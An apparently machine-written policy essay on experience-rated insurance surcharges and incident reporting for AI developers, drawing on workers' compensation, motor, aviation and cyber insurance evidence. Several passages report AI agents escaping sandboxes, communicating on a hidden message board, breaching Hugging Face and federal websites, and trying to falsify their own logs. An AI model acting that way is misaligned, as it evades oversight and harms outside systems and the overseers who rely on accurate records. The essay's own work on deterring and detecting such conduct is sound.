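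Careful developers bear some of the cost of a deposit. If a company's money could earn 15 per cent and the deposit earns 4 per cent, holding $1.5 billion with the insurer costs the company $165 million a year. That would make little difference to Alphabet, but a young company might have to delay a data centre. A bank or specialist guarantor could post a bond on the developer's behalf for a fee, and would then have its own reason to check how the developer behaves. American coal-mining law uses such bonds, which regulators release in stages as a company restores the land. Some states accepted large coal companies' own promises instead, and three of the biggest companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. A deposit for AI developers should therefore consist of money or a promise from somebody else.

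Trout finds a hint in the history of nuclear power that early payment matters. Operators have owed deferred premiums since Congress changed the law in 1975, but they didn't create a mutual insurer or an effective body for policing one another until after Three Mile Island, when they also started paying premiums in advance. This evidence is weak because the accident alone is enough to explain why they created both.

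### Charges that follow a sale

A developer that owes a large surcharge might sell its models, computers and contracts to a company with a clean record. In other industries, the rules of rating bureaus and state agencies can often pass a bad record on to the buyer if the sale happens outside bankruptcy. In bankruptcy, American courts can sell a company's property "free and clear" of other parties' interests in it, and most courts that have considered the question think an experience rating is one of those interests.

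The leading case began when OPK Biotech bought the business of Biopure, a bankrupt Massachusetts company. The state's unemployment agency treated OPK as Biopure's successor and charged it at Biopure's rate. OPK appealed to the agency and then, according to the First Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel, asked the bankruptcy court in March 2011 to enforce the sale order. The judge held in the *Memorandum of Decision on Motion to Enforce Order Authorizing Sale* that the rating was an "interest" which the state could not apply to the buyer. WilmerHale's *Free and Clear Has Broad Reach in Bankruptcy Sales* reports that the appellate panel reached the same conclusion in 2013, in direct conflict with the Sixth Circuit's earlier decision in *Wolverine Radio*. The law firm Burr & Forman (2017) calls *Wolverine Radio* an outlier among the recent cases.

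Another bankruptcy judge has since extended the reasoning to workers' compensation. WorkCompWriter's *NCCI May Not Impose Bankrupt Staffing Company’s Experience Rating on Purchaser* (2017) describes the ruling against NCCI. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, the judge acknowledged that an experience rating was an "atypical" interest in property but found it "similar enough" to the unemployment insurance rate in the Biopure case.

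A plan for AI developers would therefore need its own rule for sales, and Congress would have to write it, because bankruptcy law is federal. The rule could attach the surcharge to the model, so that whoever runs it pays. Buyers would then offer less for the model, and the seller's creditors would recover less. Lenders would probably start checking a developer's record before lending, which would add to the deterrent. But the rule might also discourage a careful company from buying a dangerous model to retire it. To avoid this, the insurer could cancel the surcharge if the buyer deleted the weights or passed a fresh inspection.

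Charging the owners would stop them from escaping through a sale. But it would weaken limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested, and it would charge many small shareholders who had no say in the developer's conduct. A narrower version could apply the record to any new company that the same controlling owners set up.

### Whether the government would collect

A government wants developers to expect a charge after an incident. But once the incident has happened, the charge can no longer prevent it, and collecting it takes money from a company that the government may need for defence or to compete with China. The government can therefore be tempted to waive the charge every time, and developers can foresee this. If a developer thinks the government is only half as likely to collect as it claims, a surcharge worth $1.22 billion deters it only as much as one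 worth $0.61 billion.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he expected the government to end up as AI's "insurer of last resort", though he did not want it writing the company's policies (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*). Weeks later, OpenAI's finance chief floated a "federal backstop", according to Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*. Altman then wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). Those guarantees concerned bad investments, not catastrophes, but a government unwilling to let OpenAI fail because of bad investments might also rescue it after a catastrophe.

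The government might even become a part-owner of an AI developer. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the reported talks and the conflict of interest a stake would create for regulators. Sebastian Mallaby argues that investors would take a stake as a sign that Washington meant to keep the company in business (*Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Council on Foreign Relations). *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump said in a September 2026 interview that he "might" take stakes in both companies. Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing one.

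The size of the government's financial conflict depends on the penalty. At the $500 billion valuation that Leicht mentions, a 5 per cent stake is worth $25 billion. Collecting $1.22 billion from OpenAI would reduce the value of the stake by about $60 million, so the government would still gain about $1.16 billion. But if it withdrew cover and the company lost a fifth of its value, the stake would lose $5 billion. Ownership is thus a bigger obstacle to withdrawing cover, which is the strongest penalty and the one the insurer needs once a developer can pay no more.

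Trump was also asked about reports that OpenAI's agents had breached federal websites. Stan reports that Trump threatened penalties the companies would find unacceptable, and added that he did not have to destroy the industry. A developer cannot tell from such an unspecified threat whether it would pay a ruinous sum or nothing. The federal review of new models has a similar defect. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that the review is voluntary and that the White House does not plan to publish its framework, so outsiders could not tell if officials made an exception.

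Some evidence suggests that governments do collect. Trout briefly examined the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and found that the companies responsible received little public charity, although they relied on the government's emergency services. Trout also notes that a disaster may bring a backlash instead of a rescue. But an oil company has competitors that can replace its output, and the public was watching the spill. A near-miss at a leading AI developer might attract much less attention, which would make a quiet waiver easier.

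Schiff (2026), in *No AI company is too big to fail*, wants Congress to make clear that taxpayers will not bail out the AI industry. A later Congress could break that promise, and refusing a bailout is different from billing a healthy company. Rules fixed in advance can do more than promises to be strict if they change what happens when officials do nothing. Under an ordinary surcharge, the developer keeps its money for as long as an official delays. If the insurer already holds a deposit, and the law forbids returning it until an independent panel certifies a clean record, the insurer keeps the money during a delay.

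The law could also require any waiver to be published with reasons, and let other developers challenge it in court. They would have a reason to do so if one developer's surcharge reduced their own premiums. Trout's 2024 proposal would spend the fees on safety research and match what developers contribute to each project. Researchers who depended on the money would also complain if the government stopped collecting it.

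Fixed rules can be wrong, and AI changes fast enough to make a price list obsolete within a year. The insurer could revise the list regularly but apply each version only to later events, so that no developer could negotiate its price after an incident. It should also set prices that a government would plausibly enforce. If officials would collect a $1.22 billion charge nine times in ten, the developer expects to pay about $1.1 billion. A theoretically correct charge of $40 billion would deter less if officials would collect it only one time in fifty, because the developer would then expect to pay $800 million.

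## Keeping the record honest

Officials can charge a developer only for events they know about, and a near-miss is easy to hide. When a driver dents another car, its owner wants the repair paid for. But if an AI agent gets out of its sandbox and an engineer shuts it down an hour later, nobody outside the company has a reason to complain, and the developer that would owe the surcharge may be the only party that knows. Hugging Face detected the July 2026 breach because it was the victim, but there was no victim to notice when OpenAI's agents first used their message board in May.

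### When a developer gains by reporting

Let *s* be the surcharge for an event that the developer reports, and *d* the chance that the insurer discovers an unreported one. Let *P* be everything the developer then pays, including the surcharge. A developer that cares only about money reports the event if:

*s* < *d* × *P*

With a surcharge of $1 billion and a 10 per cent chance of discovery, *P* has to exceed $10 billion. The threshold is $50 billion at a 2 per cent chance and $2 billion at 50 per cent. These figures assume that the penalty would come at the same time as the surcharge. If discovery takes two years longer and the developer has a *δ* of 0.5, the threshold at a 10 per cent chance rises from $10 billion to $40 billion.

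Reporting also carries legal risks that the insurer doesn't control. California is already suing OpenAI, and a developer's lawyers will expect any report to turn up in the next lawsuit. The law requires developers to report some near-misses anyway, but only a few.

*P* cannot exceed what the developer is able to pay, so there is a limit to the surcharge that it would report honestly:

| Chance of discovery | Able to pay $10 billion | Able to pay $100 billion |
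|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.1 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 50% | $5 billion | $50 billion |

The $40 billion charge in the earlier extinction example would need a chance of discovery above 40 per cent, even at the richer company.

All of this assumes that the developer has noticed the event. A developer can avoid both the surcharge and the penalty by monitoring its agents less, so the insurer also has to charge for poor monitoring.

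### Drivers who pay for small accidents themselves

Motorists face a similar choice. Many bonus-malus scales count claims regardless of their cost, so a driver may save money by paying for a small accident privately. In *La soif du bonus* (1977), Lemaire analysed this "hunger for bonus" and calculated the best strategy for Belgian drivers.

The Belgian scale that Lemaire describes in a later article had 18 classes. A driver moved down one class after a year without a claim and up two after a year with one. Suppose the premium at level 100 is €1,000. A driver in class 6 pays €850, and would pay €800 next year without a claim or €950 with one. If the driver has no more accidents, the claim adds €150 a year for five years, then €100 and €50 in the next two, for a total of €900. Ignoring interest, the driver saves money by paying privately for any damage below €900. A driver in the best class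 would lose only €150 by claiming, and so has much less reason to hide an accident.

Drivers can't usually hide a serious injury this way, so most of the missing claims are small. A motor insurer loses little when these go unreported, and it saves the cost of handling them. An insurer of AI developers would lose most of its evidence, because that evidence comes from near-misses, which cause little or no loss. A flat charge per event also gives developers the strongest reason to hide the least harmful events.

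### Injuries that never become claims

Many work injuries go unrecorded, even though the injured worker knows about the injury and has a reason to report it. Shannon and Lowe (2002), in *How Many Injured Workers Do Not File Claims for Workers' Compensation Benefits?*, surveyed 2,500 Canadian workers. Of the 143 who had an injury that qualified for compensation, 57 (40 per cent) had not claimed. Most of the 57 probably had innocent reasons, since workers with minor injuries were the least likely to file.

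Under-reporting does more damage to a rating plan if the worst employers do more of it. *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared the injuries that 38 construction contractors entered in their official logs with those they should have entered. Contractors with a poor safety climate, measured by a survey of their workers, left out 81 per cent of the injuries, while those with a good one left out 47 per cent. If AI developers behaved the same way, a careful developer with four near-misses and a careless one with ten would each report about two, and the insurer would charge them the same.

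Employers also contest the claims that workers do file. *The Impact of Workers' Compensation Experience Rating on Employer Appeals Activity* (Hyatt and Kralj, 1995) found that experience-rated employers in Ontario were more likely to challenge a claim. Some of those challenges will have been justified, but an employer gains from a successful one whether or not the workplace is safe.

Ontario's Workplace Safety and Insurance Board (WSIB) paid rebates to employers whose claims cost less than expected, and this experience rating plan became a political problem for the board. In 2010 it commissioned Harry Arthurs to review its finances, which had a gap of about $14 billion. Experience rating was the most contentious topic. At the public hearings Arthurs heard 50 to 60 accounts from workers, many about employers who had discouraged or prevented a claim, according to The Safety Mag. Arthurs acknowledged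 that most of this evidence was anecdotal. *Funding Fairness* (WSIB, 2012), the review's report, still recommended abolishing the plan unless the board acted aggressively against claim suppression, The Safety Mag reported.

Unions also objected to rebates to employers that had hidden nothing. A report for the Ontario Federation of Labour found that the board was returning millions of dollars a year to employers convicted of safety offences, some involving deaths and injuries. The board called the report inaccurate (Cottrell, 2014, *Workers' compensation board accused of rebating unsafe employers*). Experience rating can produce such rebates because an employer with one very expensive claim can still pay less than the average for its class.

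Ontario made three main changes:

- From 2008 the board withheld an employer's rebate for the year of a fatal accident.
- A 2015 law expressly banned claim suppression and raised the maximum fine for a company from $100,000 to $500,000.
- In 2020 the board replaced year-end rebates and surcharges with a premium rate that it sets in advance from up to six years of claims, and limited how far the rate can move in one year.

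Since the last change, a claim raises an employer's premium less abruptly, but it still raises it, so employers still have a reason to suppress claims. A later provincial review called for the board to maintain a statistically relevant number of audits for suppression under the new system, according to Mondaq's *Ontario Ministry of Labour releases WSIB review report*.

### Aviation reports that carry no penalty

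In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, but airlines had no way to share such a warning with one another (NASA, 2021).

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1976 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it voluntary, confidential reports of anything they think endangered safety. The FAA pays for the system but asked NASA to run it. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that people would not trust a system run by the agency that punishes them.

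Two protections encourage people to report. Under the regulation quoted in NASA (2016), the FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to take action against the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a criminal offence. The FAA can still pursue a violation it discovers from another source, but it normally waives the penalty if the person filed a report. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists some of the conditions for this waiver: the violation must have been unintentional, the person must have sent the report within 10 days, and they must have had no violation on record in the previous five years.

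By September 2017 the system had received more than 1,485,000 reports and issued over 6,350 hazard alerts, according to NASA (2017). Reports were arriving at nearly 8,000 a month, more than twice the programme's lifetime average. We can't tell from that growth whether flying had become more dangerous, because people also report more when they trust the system more. For the same reason, an insurer could not fairly rate an airline by the number of reports its pilots sent.

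### Charging less for an event the developer reports

An industry learns most when developers report every near-miss, but charging them for near-misses gives them a reason to hide some. METR (2026), which faced no such charge, described two security near-misses of its own, a stolen access key in March and a failed attempt to reach internal data in May, and explained how it had responded. METR also had its own reason to disclose them, since it depends on a reputation for openness. A developer facing a $1 billion surcharge for a similar account would probably disclose less.

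The insurer can avoid part of this conflict by keeping the surcharge for a promptly reported event just below *d* × *P*, the amount a developer expects to pay if it hides the event. A higher surcharge adds no deterrence, because the developer can hide the event and still expect to pay only *d* × *P*. If the chance of discovery, *d*, is 10 per cent and the penalty, *P*, is $4 billion, a developer facing a $1 billion surcharge hides the event and expects to pay $400 million. If the surcharge is $390 million, the developer reports the event, and its incentive to prevent it is almost the same. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) proved the general result in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. The insurer has to guess *d*, though, and it should guess low, because the developer will hide the event if the surcharge is even slightly above the limit.

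A smaller charge for reported events that rises with delay keeps some incentive both to report problems and to prevent them. If the plan charged nothing for reported events and punished only late or hidden ones, developers would report everything, but the plan would no longer encourage them to prevent near-misses. The delay should run from the day staff first notice the problem. At OpenAI, a charge that grew every week would have given managers a reason to ask about the message board in June, before the company opened a security incident.

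The insurer could also refund part of the charge once an inspector confirms that the developer has fixed the cause. It should keep the rest, or developers will wait for an event before making repairs.

A different solution is to separate safety reporting from rating, as aviation does. Developers would send full reports to a safety body that could warn other developers but could not tell the insurer. The insurer could still charge for an event it found on its own, but it would waive the penalty for hiding the event if the developer had told the safety body in time. The developer would lose nothing by reporting. As in aviation, the protection would exclude deliberate violations and events that seriously harmed outsiders.

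This works less well with five companies than with hundreds of thousands of pilots. NASA can remove a pilot's name from a report, but other AI researchers could often guess which developer had trained the model, even from an anonymous report. The safety body might also learn that a developer was close to disaster and be unable to tell the insurer. Legislators could allow exceptions for emergencies, but each exception would make developers a little less willing to report. Above all, separate channels leave the insurer knowing only about the events it can discover itself.

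### Making events harder to hide

AI systems can record almost everything they do, which gives their developers an advantage over factories. A developer could keep its own logs and send the insurer a short digital fingerprint of each day's file. The fingerprint would reveal no secrets, but it would no longer match if the developer later altered the file. The recording has to happen where AI agents can't interfere with it, since OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their own records. The insurer could treat missing hours as if an event had occurred in them, so that a developer could not save money by switching off the logs.

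Someone still has to read the logs. If the insurer inspects the logs from a random 10 per cent of days and its reviewers recognise four in five of the events recorded there, the chance of discovering any given event is 8 per cent. The penalty for hiding a $1 billion event then has to exceed $12.5 billion to deter the developer from hiding it.

Employees can raise that chance much further. Suppose 50 people know about an event and each has a 1 per cent chance of telling the insurer, independently of the others. The chance that at least one tells is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent, so the penalty need only be about $2.5 billion. If fear of losing their jobs cuts each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one tells falls to about 5 per cent and the penalty has to exceed $20 billion. Staff who own company shares also lose money from a surcharge, which makes them less likely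 to speak.

In October 2026 three former OpenAI employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, alleged that the company had dismissed them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says the three mishandled sensitive information (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the firings show that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Whichever account is right, colleagues who cannot tell a protected warning from a leak will tend to stay silent.

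California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, mainly employees whose work involves managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A rating plan would need to protect anyone who knows about a rated event, and to establish in advance that telling the insurer never breaches a duty of confidence. The plan could also pay for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases. At 10 per cent, the reward from a $10 billion penalty would be $1 billion, enough to tempt someone to exaggerate a problem or let it grow, so the insurer should cap its rewards.

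### Examiners inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders who test only a finished model would have missed the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Two developers have recently let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models) as assessors. The table compares three of these arrangements.

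| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | An agreed scope, with pre-approved employees | A few models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| What the developer can keep out of the public report | Material in predefined categories, as Anthropic judges | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

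EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms for METR at Anthropic and reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. The terms at OpenAI come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). METR, Apollo Research and Transluce may all tell readers when redactions have affected their conclusions.

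METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first major report from inside the company, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to supply the unredacted report and accepted that withholding the evidence made METR's work hard for others to verify.

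A public insurer could accept this kind of secrecy. Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, who keep most of their findings confidential but report to an authority that can act on them. Transluce, by contrast, will give its unredacted findings only to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models covers the type of model that carried out most of the July attack, but it would matter less if an insurer could read those results.

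Limits on access are harder for an insurer to accept because they reduce the chance of finding a hidden event. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied to NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

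Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors also give the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. This delay is sensible for security flaws, which others could exploit. An insurer should still hear of each finding immediately, so that a quick repair doesn't keep the event off the record.

Both companies agreed to these arrangements when a bad finding carried no surcharge. If an insurer began to base surcharges on METR's reports, a developer could narrow the next agreement or decline to sign one, and its staff would talk to METR less openly. The insurer would therefore do better to leave the voluntary evaluators out of the rating and use its own examiners, with a legal right to enter a developer's premises, choose whom they interview and read internal messages.

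## Testing whether such plans change behaviour

An accurate record lets an insurer charge the right developer, but the charge does little good unless it leads developers to take more care. Economists have looked for that effect among employers and drivers since the 1970s. The results are moderately encouraging, though economists often can't tell whether people became safer or just got better at keeping accidents off their records.

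### Deaths and injuries at work

Claims can fall because fewer workers are hurt or because employers discourage injured workers from claiming. Deaths are better evidence because they are hard to hide. Moore and Viscusi (1989) combined a 1982 survey of American households with new national figures on deaths at work, and estimated that death rates would be more than 20 per cent higher without workers' compensation. Generous benefits may make workers less careful, but they also raise employers' premiums, and the effect of higher premiums seems to have been stronger. The estimate is for workers' compensation as a whole, not experience rating alone, and it extrapolates from differences in benefits to an economy with none.

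Bruce and Atkins (1993), in *Efficiency Effects of Premium-Setting Regimes under Workers' Compensation*, came closer to isolating the effect of experience rating. They followed death rates in Ontario's forestry and construction industries as both moved from flat to experience-rated premiums, and found strong support for their prediction that employers would put more resources into safety. But two industries are a small sample, and other changes in those industries at the same time could have contributed to the result.

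John Ruser, an American government economist, compared employers of different sizes instead. A large employer gains more by preventing injuries, because its premium depends more on its own record. Higher benefits encourage workers at employers of every size to claim, but if experience rating works, they should raise recorded injuries less at large workplaces. Ruser's 2008 survey of the field in Workers' Compensation Policy Review reports that a 10 per cent rise in weekly benefits increased injury rates by 3.8 to 7.7 per cent at workplaces with fewer than 100 staff, and by at most 1.8 per cent at those with more than 500.

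Employer size is only a rough proxy for experience rating. A one-person safety department costs the same for ten workers as for a thousand, so large employers may manage risk better regardless of what their insurers charge. Ruser's earlier study of 25 manufacturing industries, *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries*, also found weaker support for an effect of experience rating on injuries that led to lost workdays than on injuries of all kinds.

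Chelius and Smith found no effect from experience rating in two studies, published in 1983 and 1993. They suggested that the premium changes were too small and came too late, or that employers didn't understand the formula. Thomason and Pozzebon (2002) collected data on the practices of 450 firms in Quebec and found that experience rating led firms to improve safety, but also to contest claims and hurry injured staff back to work.

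In *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating*, Tompa, Cullen and McLeod (2012) graded the evidence by the number, quality and consistency of the studies. They found moderate evidence that introducing experience rating is associated with fewer injuries (six studies) and that a higher degree of experience rating is associated with fewer and less severe injuries (seven studies). The 2007 review they updated, *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms*, found strong evidence for a different tool, the citations and fines that safety inspectors impose on particular firms. This difference favours billing a developer for a specific event over adjusting its premium gradually.

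Even fines may lose their effect. Ruser describes research on American factories which found that an inspection ending in a fine cut injuries by 19 per cent between 1979 and 1985, 11 per cent between 1987 and 1991, and a statistically insignificant 1 per cent between 1992 and 1998. The researchers speculated that rising workers' compensation costs had already made employers pay more attention to hazards, leaving less for inspectors to achieve.

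A more recent study, Campolieti, Hyatt and Thomason's *Experience Rating, Work Injuries and Benefit Costs* (2006), followed 4,293 firms in British Columbia that had paid flat industry rates until 1986 or 1987. After that, a firm's record could raise or lower its premium by up to a third. Of the four kinds of claim they examined, they report that the two mildest, for medical care alone and for short absences, became less frequent. The other two were permanent disabilities and deaths. Minor claims are the easiest to suppress, so this is weak evidence of safer work. Nine in ten of the firms also joined the plan in the same year, which left few others to compare them with.

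In 2004 Ontario sharply increased the degree of experience rating for every firm in its plan. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation*, a study of 21,558 of these firms, found that most types of claim became less frequent afterwards. But the declines were in line with long-term trends, and their uneven pattern suggested that some firms were managing claims rather than reducing hazards.

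*A comparative analysis of the financial incentives of two distinct experience-rating programs* (Tompa, McLeod and Mustard, 2016) compares British Columbia, which set premiums in advance, with Ontario, which adjusted them afterwards. In both provinces, a firm's past premium adjustments were linked to its later claims. The Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating design differences lead to different outcomes in Ontario and B.C* (2016) reports that claims fell further in Ontario but that the reductions lasted longer in British Columbia. Ending a trial after its first good year could therefore lead to the wrong design being chosen.

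### Charging drivers for offences

Motor insurers have many more policyholders to study. In 2003 Abbring, Chiappori and Pinquet tested whether French drivers respond to the bonus-malus scale. Each claim multiplies a driver's premium coefficient by 1.25, so a driver who starts at 1 adds 0.25 with the first claim and 0.31 with the second. A driver who cares about the premium should become more careful after the first claim, because the next one would cost more. Dionne, Michaud and Pinquet (2012) explain in *A Review of Recent Theoretical and Empirical Analyses of Asymmetric Information* that this is hard to test because people who have had a claim tend to be worse drivers and will have more claims anyway. Abbring and his colleagues separated the two effects by studying how claims followed one another over time, and found no evidence that drivers became more careful.

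That result is weaker evidence against experience rating than it sounds, because the method can detect a change in care after a claim but would miss any care that the scale encourages in all drivers all the time.

Quebec provides the closest test of charging for precursors. A public body, the Société de l'assurance automobile du Québec (SAAQ), is the only insurer of injuries on the province's roads. It charged every driver the same until December 1992, when it added a premium based on traffic offences rather than accidents. Each conviction carries demerit points, and every two years drivers pay according to the points they received in the previous two years.

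| Demerit points in two years | Premium for the next two years (Canadian dollars) | Share of drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 50 | 93.7% |
| 4–7 | 100 | 4.9% |
| 8–11 | 174 | 1.1% |
| 12–14 | 286 | 0.2% |
| 15 or more | 398 | 0.1% |

Under this plan, a driver pays for running a red light at an empty crossing, as a developer would pay for a containment failure that harmed nobody. *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving* (Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues, 2011) uses the records of about 40,000 drivers from 1983 to 1996. Average recorded offences fell from 17.6 a year per 100 drivers before the reform to 15.4 afterwards, a drop of 12.5 per cent, or 15 per cent after adjusting for things such as drivers' ages and where they lived.

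Because the SAAQ insured everybody, the study had no control group. The researchers tried to create one from drivers with birthdays between August 1992, when the government announced the reform, and December, when it began. Those drivers had no reason to change until their birthdays had passed. But four months was too short, and on average only one driver in twelve was in this position, so the comparison produced no significant result. The number of recorded offences also depends on policing as well as driving. Officers may have given more warnings and fewer tickets once a ticket cost more. In earlier years, accidents had fallen while recorded offences stayed roughly level, probably because the police had more radar and caught more people.

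The size of the response is also puzzling. The researchers calculated that the reform added only about $12 on average to the cost of an offence that already carried a $130 fine, yet offences fell by 15 per cent. Just before a premium was due, another offence would cost a driver with no points an expected extra $2.32 and a driver with two points $47.65, but the researchers found no significant difference in response between drivers with different numbers of points. Many drivers may have reacted to news of the reform or to an exaggerated idea of the charge, whereas an AI developer would work out the exact price.

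It is less certain that the plan prevented accidents, although points do predict them. In the same data, a driver with seven points was about 1.8 times as likely to have an accident as a similar driver with none, and Dionne and Pinquet (2005), in *Mesure des effets incitatifs à la prudence au volant*, also found that points predict accidents well. But Pinquet and colleagues also looked at drivers approaching the 15 points at which they would lose their licences, and the results are a warning for AI insurers. Going from seven points to nine cut a driver's risk of another offence by 19 per cent, with no similar fall in the risk of an accident. The data included accidents that were not the driver's fault, which could have hidden an improvement. Alternatively, these drivers may have watched for radar and otherwise driven as before.

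The plan has at least survived politically. The SAAQ has charged drivers from their first demerit point since 2008, and Carscoops reports that drivers with points face significantly higher licence fees in 2026.

### The dispute over cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers data breaches, ransomware and similar attacks, resembles AI insurance more closely than motor insurance does, and its history is discouraging. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the market grow. Officials hoped that insurers would discover which precautions worked and give discounts to companies that took them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that most insurers instead set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security pays the same as before.

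Schwarcz and Wolff give several reasons. Companies kept many incidents quiet, and attackers changed their methods, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers. Insurers also relied on questionnaires, and a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication even if it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. CSIS adds that the market took about twenty years to mature and still never developed a way to verify such answers. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI systems to be even harder to assess and would rely on regulation instead.

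This evidence is more about insurers than about the companies they insure. Most insurers never offered companies a premium that rewards good security, so the evidence can't show that companies ignore such premiums.

Trout argued in December 2025 that even crude premiums restrain the scale of a dangerous activity. If an insurer charges every developer $1 for each hour that an AI agent runs, a developer will drop a project that earns only 50 cents an hour before insurance. But better monitoring of the remaining projects will not lower the developer's premium.

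Trout (2026) replies to Schwarcz and Wolff in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurance is profitable, so crude measures must track total risk fairly well. That is true, but profits show only that premiums cover claims, and Trout gives no evidence that premiums lead companies to cut back risky activity.

Trout's argument about conditions of cover is stronger. Cyber insurers now agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and software that watches individual computers for intrusions. Some scan their customers' systems continuously instead of sending a yearly questionnaire. Insurers could do something similar for AI by attacking live systems in controlled tests, which is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant. Trout has an interest in the question as an employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps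 insurers price AI risk, though the research predates the job.

A public insurer would avoid some of the obstacles that Schwarcz and Wolff describe. It would have no competitors to undercut it by skipping expensive inspections, and the law could give it access to a developer's systems. But it would still have to decide which precautions work, and experts have not yet agreed on how to secure AI systems.

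### From thousands of firms to five developers

All of these studies had more subjects than a study of AI developers would. Suppose five developers average two near-misses each a year, and a plan reduces the number by 15 per cent, as Quebec's did for offences. Over three years the expected total falls from 30 to 25.5, a difference that chance could easily produce. If near-misses are independent, researchers would need more than 60 years of records from before the plan and as many from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The Quebec sample, by comparison, contained nearly 7,000 offences a year.

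The plan's effect would be easier to detect if it were larger or if the events being counted were more common. If the plan halved near-misses, about five years of data on either side of its introduction would be enough. If it cut them by only 15 per cent but each developer had 200 minor containment failures a year, eight months would be enough. That assumes the failures are independent, but hundreds of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 acted together.

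Comparing the years before a plan with the years after is unreliable when technology changes fast. The comparison is difficult even in old industries, where injuries rise in economic booms because employers add overtime and hire inexperienced staff. An AI developer may release several models during a trial, and any of them could change its rate of near-misses more than the charge does.

The charges discussed here are also far larger than any that have been studied. If Chelius and Smith found no effect because the premium changes were small, slow and confusing, a prompt bill for $1 billion should have more effect. But it would also give a developer more reason to keep a single event off its record than any employer in these studies had.

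No trial could measure the effect on catastrophe directly. If the industry's risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of ten years without one is 99.0 per cent. A plan that halved the risk would raise that chance to 99.5 per cent, so ten years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the plan had worked. Intermediate events can test an insurer's forecasts, but an insurer can forecast accidents well without preventing any. By Trout's account, nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while a government report had put it at once in 20,000 years.

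### How to judge a pilot

Because there are few developers, a pilot could randomise within each one. Suppose the insurer defines six kinds of event, such as sandbox escapes, entry into outsiders' systems and tampering with logs. For each developer, it draws three kinds at random to charge for in the first year, and records the other three without charging for them until the second. Both groups of events come from the same models in the same year, so a new release is less likely to distort the comparison.

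With five developers, the insurer could make that draw in 3.2 million ways. If it instead picked two whole developers to start first, it could choose from only ten pairs. Even if those two improved the most, the chance of picking them by luck would be one in ten.

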